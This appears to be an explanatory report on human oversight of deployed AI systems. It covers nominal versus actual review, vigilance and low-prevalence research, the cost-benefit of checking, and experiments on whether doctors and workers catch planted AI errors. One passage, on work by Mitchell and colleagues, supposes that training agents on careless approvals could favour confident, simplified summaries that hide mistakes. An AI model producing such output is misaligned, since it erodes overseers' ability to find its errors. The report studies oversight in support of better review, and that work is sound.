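# Human review of deployed AI systems: what is claimed and what is done

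## What human review of AI decisions is meant to do

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks an automated system's output before it takes effect, or soon after. Suppose software at a benefits office recommends stopping a claimant's payments. An officer sees the recommendation on a screen and clicks "approve", and the software logs the case as "reviewed". The log entry is good evidence that the officer clicked the button, but no evidence that the officer opened the claimant's file or was free to refuse.

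*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output enters review, calls human review "a load-bearing premise of contemporary AI governance". This report distinguishes nominal review from actual review. Nominal review is the human check that is claimed in a policy, law or product description. In actual review, a person opens the item, examines the evidence, understands it, and can and does change the outcome.

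Other writers make much the same distinction under other names. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which somebody questions the evidence and the reasoning. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. Earlier, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, classified decisions by both whether a human has real influence over them and whether one appears to. They worry that when the appearance doesn't match the reality, the person affected loses a meaningful chance to contest the decision, and the public cannot debate automation that it does not see.

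### Where a review can fail

For a wrong output to come out right, six things have to happen in a row.

1. The item reaches a person. Many systems send only some outputs to review, and nobody can catch a mistake in the rest. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, illustrates the point with a routing experiment on one task and one model, though it did not observe any reviewers' decisions.
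2. The person opens it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices. Many processed them without proper review, under targets that favoured volume, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025).
3. The person examines the evidence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 82 AI-graded test answers and 20 minutes to check them, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.
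4. The person understands it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers who received scores from a tool for predicting severe partner violence reportedly often lacked the training to interpret them.
5. The person has the power and the time to change it. Polish job advisers could formally override software that sorted the unemployed into three categories of support. They had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.
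6. The change is right. A reviewer can overrule a correct output, or replace one mistake with another.

The Basque and Polish cases also come from the EDPS, which chose them to illustrate mistaken assumptions about oversight. They show that each failure happens, but not how often. Even if each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten when the one before it has succeeded, only about 53 of every 100 wrong items are corrected (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

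High volume weakens several steps of review at once. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that people can easily submit ever more AI-generated material while the capacity to review it grows slowly, so review becomes nominal once the inflow persistently exceeds capacity. Even a reviewer with ample time may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

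### Approving and monitoring

A human is in the loop when nothing happens until a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains the difference in causal terms. The person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without their contribution. The person on the loop is a switch, because the process reaches a decision by default and the person can block or alter it. For example, software that acts on its suggestion only if the user approves has a gate, while software that acts unless the user vetoes the suggestion within a short time has a switch.

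One person can be both a gate and a switch, for different processes. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a driver is a gate for lane changes, because the driver must confirm each one, and a switch for the route, because the driver may overrule the car's choice. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux also count as a form of control.

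Baum and Laux argue that a person who monitors an AI system and can intervene may provide better oversight than one who must approve every decision, even though no decision takes effect without the approver. They define oversight as requiring a person with systematic preparation who consciously monitors the system and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading the decisions is causally necessary to all of them but does not meet this definition. A supervisor who monitors the system well can meet it without approving anything. The two roles can also conflict, because the approver is a working part of the process, and familiarity with it may reduce the critical distance that an overseer needs.

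This argument rests on definitions, and Baum and Laux do not compare how actual approvers and monitors perform. They acknowledge that monitoring also has a weakness, because it demands sustained vigilance from somebody who is not engaged in the work. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. A decision that needs approval does not take effect if nobody attends to it, whereas a monitored decision does, so the case for monitoring over approval holds only where somebody really monitors.

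### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does.
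- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for everyone's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

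Workplace rules can affect these conditions in unexpected ways. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may make them more attentive. But Sterz and colleagues point out that if only overrides must be explained, a reviewer who doubts an output but can't readily say why may let it stand.

The paper also treats the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, so it equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an organisation that withholds the means of review from its reviewers also loses its moral grounds for blaming them.

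How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. The conditions are more useful as a checklist than as a measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they have not been empirically validated as a universal test, but still applies them to its author's own approval queue for a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. The queue failed because the software assembled commands without validating them, which weakened the link between the proposal the reviewer saw and the command that ran.

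A 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, produced a definition focused on results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a reviewer who meets all four conditions can still be ineffective if the system hardly ever errs, because there is little harm to prevent.

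The Dagstuhl definition also allows for several overseers at different distances from the individual decision. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient oversees the system in real time. A developer may watch for declining accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer may order the hospital to have the model retrained. Baum and Laux see such layers as a remedy when the only person who could plausibly oversee individual decisions is the one who already approves them.

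### The jobs a reviewer may have

Reducing risk is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Some, such as slowing a fast system down or preserving somebody's employment, have little to do with accuracy. For decisions about individual people, four purposes matter most.

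The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. This includes adapting a generally sound output to an unusual case, such as when a treatment recommendation assumes that blood transfusions are an option but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, that accused people of fraud and began to seize tax refunds and wages without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. Reviewers therefore still let through many false accusations. The two percentages do not show what share of false accusations reviewers caught, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the rest.

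A reviewer may also be there to take responsibility. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the reviewer serves as a "liability sponge", taking blame that might belong to those who designed, bought or deployed the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such scapegoating because these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Overseers seem to sense when they lack control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one.

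Human review is also meant to give the affected person a hearing. Defenders of this purpose hold that letting a machine settle something important about a person treats that person as an object, and that people should be able to give their side. A low number of complaints does not necessarily mean that all is well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know the procedure, or may fear that using it will count against them. It also raises the question of whether a different judge really re-examines the case.

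Last, a human can give a decision legitimacy by offering reasons people can accept. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived legitimacy of legal decisions fell as AI involvement rose. They also warn that a human presence may make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's explanation is accurate.

These jobs call for different powers. A reviewer must be able to change the result to correct errors, but only needs to understand a decision to justify it. Detection rates measure only how well a reviewer catches errors. They don't show whether the reviewer listens to claimants, since a reviewer can do either job well and the other badly.

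### Counting caught and missed errors

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a person reviews them all.

| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer approves | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Reviewer overrides | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them, which is 5 percent in this example. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output, and there are 49 in this example. The approval rate is the share of outputs that reviewers accept unchanged, here 95.1 percent. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject or correct, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject, here 19 of 950, or 2 percent.

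An approval rate alone shows very little about how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who rejected 49 items at random would have the same 95.1 percent approval rate and would catch, on average, two or three of the 50 errors. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a high share of unchanged approvals may mean that the model is good or that the review is ceremonial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* observes that frequent correction does not prove good oversight either, since the corrections may be mistaken. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule applies only when there are enough items, because at a base error rate of 5 percent, a batch of 20 contains no errors about 36 percent of the time.

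Detection rates need to be considered together with false-rejection rates, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) accordingly treats the search for inaccurate and unfair outputs as a problem of signal detection. If every override makes a wrong output right or a correct output wrong, review reduces the 50 errors in the table to 39, made up of 20 that the reviewer missed and 19 new ones. On the same assumption, with base error rate *e*, detection rate *d* and false-rejection rate *f*, review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. At the table's values, *f* must stay below about 3.2 percent. This limit falls as the machine becomes more accurate. If only 1 percent of its outputs are wrong and the reviewer still catches 60 percent of those, *f* must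 stay below about 0.6 percent.

All these figures except the approval rate and the count of overrides require somebody to know which outputs were wrong, and the kinds of evidence differ most on this point. Experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can calculate detection and false-rejection rates, but often for people whose decisions have no consequences. Planted errors, which are known mistakes slipped into a working queue, measure detection on the job, but only for the sorts of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Hospital records and the logs of coding agents cover many real decisions. They can show approval rates and handling time, the time a reviewer spends on one item, but seldom whether each item was right. Appeals against content moderation cover only decisions that someone contested, and investigations tend to begin after something has gone wrong. Surveys collect what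 reviewers believe about their own work. A 95 percent approval rate in a hospital's records and a 60 percent detection rate in a laboratory can both be accurate, but neither can be used in place of the other.

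## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

A reviewer may approve a wrong output without looking at it, look and miss the mistake, or spot the mistake and decide that rejecting the output is not worth the trouble. Psychologists and engineers were studying such lapses in control rooms and on radar watches decades before anyone reviewed AI output. Their work suggests that review tends to weaken as the machine gets better, though much of it concerns tasks unlike reading a benefits claim or approving a program's next command.

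### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator stands by. Designers may think the operator is unreliable and try to automate the job. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including watching the computer and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has long only monitored may handle the controls like a novice when the process is already going wrong. Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had learnt by hand, which later operators would never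 acquire. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing now. On manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but a person who must step in at once does not have that time.

Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" for a further reason. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and works faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when it conflicts with the computer's. Designers could make the computer use methods and a pace that people can follow, but this may be less efficient. The problem is smaller when an output is easier to check than to produce. For example, a reviewer who could not have written a legal brief can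 still look up whether the cases it cites exist.

Bainbridge's paper is short and theoretical. It draws on other people's experiments and does not measure how often operators fail. It also does not claim that people always rely on the machine. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. But if the paper's argument is right, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

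### Attention and habit

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on how long people can keep watch, a problem the Royal Air Force had raised. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That claim is stronger than these figures support, since they show a gradual decline. Mackworth also found that breaks, shorter watches and feedback on performance helped.

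These experiments apply most directly to a person on the loop, who waits for a signal that may never come. A person in the loop has to respond to every item, but can do so without thinking. Plants have made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that keeps appearing and is usually harmless. It depends on how often the prompt has turned out not to matter, whereas the decline in vigilance depends on time spent watching. Rest may therefore restore vigilance without undoing habituation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes something similar among users of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. These users approve one permission prompt after another and eventually stop paying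 close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". The paper's support for the term is thin, consisting of an engineering page by the AI company Anthropic, an anonymous online encyclopedia of coding practices, a working paper on traps for AI agents, and a 2013 study of boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and see whether users catch fewer of them as a session goes on.

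Other work, as well as time and repetition, can draw attention away from a machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, and on automation bias. They proposed that both depend on where people direct their attention, though earlier researchers had mostly treated the two separately. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one. A busy person attends to the work that will go wrong without them, and a machine with a good record doesn't seem to need watching. Automation bias can then lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation without weighing the contrary evidence.

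If attention explains complacency, even a conscientious reviewer can be complacent. But attention is only part of the explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that technical, psychological, social and normative factors all contribute to automation bias and affect one another, which makes it hard to combat. They also note that the bias is hard to prove in a given case, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

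### Rare errors and the reviewer's threshold

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, used data from a baggage-screening game in which some targets were much rarer. Players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

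Rarity might make people worse at seeing a target, or it might make them slower to believe that they have seen one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Applied to review, it assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The usual model draws the impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting, so it marks the point on the scale beyond which an output looks bad enough to reject. Sensitivity can be calculated from two observed rates:

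*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The reviewer in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs had a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-rejection rate of 2 percent. That gives 0.25 − (−2.05), or a *d′* of about 2.3. Other reviewers with exactly the same sensitivity could have produced very different results:

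| Evidence wanted before rejecting | False-rejection rate | Detection rate | Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | Correct outputs rejected, of 950 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A great deal | 0.2% | 28% | 14 | 2 |
| As in the earlier table | 2% | 60% | 30 | 19 |
| Little | 10% | 85% | 42 | 95 |

The last reviewer's detection rate is three times the first's, but the two are equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

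The rarity of targets seems to affect mainly how much evidence people require before reporting one (their criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) hardly differed (0.13 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The size of the criterion shift is uncertain because fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data, and because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

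Reviewers can be right to want more evidence before rejecting an output when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer has a *d′* of 2.3 and treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. If 1 output in 20 is wrong, the best criterion catches about 45 percent of the wrong ones. If 1 in 2,000 is wrong, it catches fewer than 2 percent, because there are 1,999 correct outputs for every wrong one and a looser criterion would add more false rejections than catches. If a missed error is instead 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the best criterion at 1 in 2,000 catches about 44 percent of the wrong outputs, but the reviewer also rejects about 32 correct outputs for every wrong one caught. An organisation that wants its reviewers to find rare, serious errors therefore has to tolerate many unnecessary rejections.

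How well the laboratory effect applies to AI review depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after each trial whether they were right, which few workplaces do. Some studies have found the opposite effect when people classify items one at a time without feedback. As one category becomes rarer, they begin to include borderline cases in it. Someone who judges AI summaries one by one and never learns which were wrong may be more like those participants than like a baggage screener. Still, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the laboratory effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so it is not confined to students looking for letters.

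Attention may also explain part of it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 percent of 1,420 trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. This surprised them, and they concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The experiment relied on people's own reports and did not control when their minds wandered, so it cannot establish what caused the misses. The result also fits poorly with the pooled studies, because one would expect mind wandering to reduce sensitivity.

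Willpower may not help much. A researcher in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour and cannot overcome it by reminding themselves that the search is important. But the title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that motivation may make some difference.

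### When a check does not pay

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer may have good reason to skip a check. In a simple cost-benefit model, checking an output pays only if

base error rate × chance of catching the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $1, and catches 60 percent of wrong outputs. A wrong output that gets through costs the organisation $10,000. The consequence for the reviewer is much smaller, perhaps an awkward conversation they would pay $100 to avoid.

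| Base error rate | Cost of the check | Expected benefit to the organisation | Expected benefit to the reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 20 | $1 | $300 | $3 |
| 1 in 200 | $1 | $30 | $0.30 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1 | $3 | $0.03 |

When 1 output in 20 is wrong, both the reviewer and the organisation gain from the check. At 1 in 2,000, the organisation still gains, since 2,000 checks cost $2,000 and prevent $6,000 of expected harm, but the reviewer spends a dollar's worth of effort to avoid three cents' worth of trouble. With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile for the reviewer once fewer than 1 output in 60 is wrong, and for the organisation only below 1 in 6,000. Between those two rates, skipping the check is rational for the reviewer but bad for the organisation. A reviewer who skips checks will also rarely see a bad result, because at 1 error in 2,000, a day's batch of 200 outputs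 contains no errors about nine times in ten.

In the model, the chance of catching an error is fixed, but the search experiments suggest that it falls as errors become rarer. If it drops below 20 percent in this example, checking at 1 in 2,000 is no longer worthwhile even for the organisation. False rejections, which the formula leaves out, reduce the benefit of checking further. An organisation in this position might do better to review fewer items, choosing those that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were.

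A quota discourages checking because time spent on one item is taken from the next. Robodebt's volume targets put its staff under this sort of pressure. If only rejections need a written reason, rejecting takes more effort than approving. Even after checking an item, reviewers then want stronger evidence before they reject it (a higher criterion), so they catch fewer errors although their ability to spot them (sensitivity) is unchanged.

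Fear of blame can push reviewers towards approval, because they can say the machine recommended a bad output they approved but have no such excuse for overruling a good one. Where reviewers can lose their jobs over a missed error, the same fear may lead them to reject too much. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. The second recommendation is hard to follow with agents, since the person answering the prompts is usually the user who wants the task finished.

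### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Beyond approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

The argument starts with the user's workload. While pursuing their own goal, users of an agent must judge each action, keep track of the plan and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on quick judgements. Because they do less of the underlying work, they get less practice at it and lose track of what the agent has done. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simplified summaries, which make mistakes even harder to find.

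The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, and some steps in its argument have much stronger support than others. Its most direct evidence is on quick judgements. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied developers who use software agents and found that the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This study describes how people oversee agents but doesn't show that they have become less capable of it. Researchers have measured a loss of skill in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance, but that is a different job from overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone finds errors. The paper's claim that overseers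 lose track of the situation rests largely on older automation research, including a 1995 paper on operators who are "out of the loop".

The training loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, which makes the loop plausible, but no case in which training on careless approvals made an agent harder to oversee.

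Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is running. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that users seldom study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. A third objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. The cost-benefit model supports a weaker version of this objection: as agents make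 fewer errors, fewer checks are worth making, unless people also give them tasks where an error does more harm.

Users who stop checking may have lost the ability to catch errors, or only a reason to look for them. Faster and more frequent approvals fit either explanation, and also fit an agent that has improved. To tell the first two apart, researchers could follow the same users for several months and occasionally offer them a reward for each planted error they catch. If their detection rate recovers as soon as there is a reward, they had mostly stopped trying, and better incentives might be enough. If it stays below its starting level even with the reward, they have lost some ability that incentives alone will not restore.

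## Experiments: do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Across the studies below, the share of a machine's mistakes that people catch ranges from under a third to more than four-fifths, depending on the mistake and the task. Researchers who know the right answers make some of the machine's advice wrong on purpose, show it to people and count how often they follow it. In many of these studies, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using an AI, so that they could choose which items were wrong.

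If people do worse with wrong advice than with no advice, the advice has harmed them. But some experiments compare people who received wrong advice with people who received right advice, and the gap between those groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a reliable system starts making mistakes. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a supposed AI. They told the participants that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation. But its advice was correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of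 the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, an extra clue that something was wrong.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors caught 58 percent of the errors there. Half of the doctors had to classify each sound before they saw the advice. Their unaided accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. After the experiment, only 12.5 percent of all participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5 percent.

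*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Examiners scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in.

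Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 85 percent on average and those given the flawed set scored 73 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group with the flawed set also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76 percent of cases compared with 91 percent. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the gap on the three flawed cases was about twice as large as the average gap. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from being misled and how much from not getting correct advice.

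In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source has this effect. Some evidence supports their view. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If the doctors' problem is how they take advice in general, a course on the weaknesses of language models will not help much. Whatever the cause, doctors still miss machine errors that organisations rely on them to catch.

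Two experiments with mammograms, which Sánchez also reviews, illustrate the two comparisons. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 percent for very experienced readers. In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The second study is better evidence of harm because it compares the same readers on the same cases, though its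 sample of readers is very small.

### Errors that hide themselves

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn that a machine's advice is bad when they can see how their patients fare. It used an invented disease and an invented drug. In the first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. In both groups, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so the labels did not predict who would benefit from treatment.

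The doctors treated 89 percent of the patients labelled "high" and 56 percent of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, 118 doctors rated the drug, which had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. They rated it 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

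People who follow a system's label can lose the evidence that would show it is wrong. A doctor who treats 89 percent of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated, far too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. Many treated patients get better, and the doctor credits the drug. Reviewers in other fields can have the same problem. A bank that rejects every applicant its software marks as risky never finds out which of them would have repaid.

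Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been sensible to defer. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Doctors also learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This defence is stronger for the decisions to treat than for the ratings, because the doctors had the evidence they needed to rate correctly, or would have had it if they had left more patients untreated. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, so medical training did not visibly protect the doctors on this task.

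### Which mistakes people catch

The largest of these experiments shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, and judged whether the figure given with each was correct. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. They modelled the errors on those a language model had made on the same kind of table.

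| Error in the extracted figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---:|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the definition given in the instructions | 31% |

To catch the first two kinds, a worker only needed to compare the figure with the table. To catch the third, the worker had to understand the rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. Lack of understanding also led workers to reject correct figures. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of workers accepted it.

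None of this showed in how long workers took. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and the time was the same whether their own answer was right or wrong. Those who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other factors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

Doctors did much worse than these workers at an easier-looking task. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor fixed all four. One error was a misspelt medicine name. Five doctors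 caught another, in a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The difference in tasks may explain the contrast with the emissions study. The online workers each had one number to verify and were asked directly whether it was right. The doctors were finishing a fluent letter and had to think of checking it for errors themselves. Sometimes the error was an omission, so there was no wrong word on the screen to notice.

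The doctors' edits were a poor guide to whether they had caught an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35 and 45 percent of doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited a flawed draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts edited drafts as reviewed drafts would wrongly record that those doctors had caught the error.

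### Discriminatory advice

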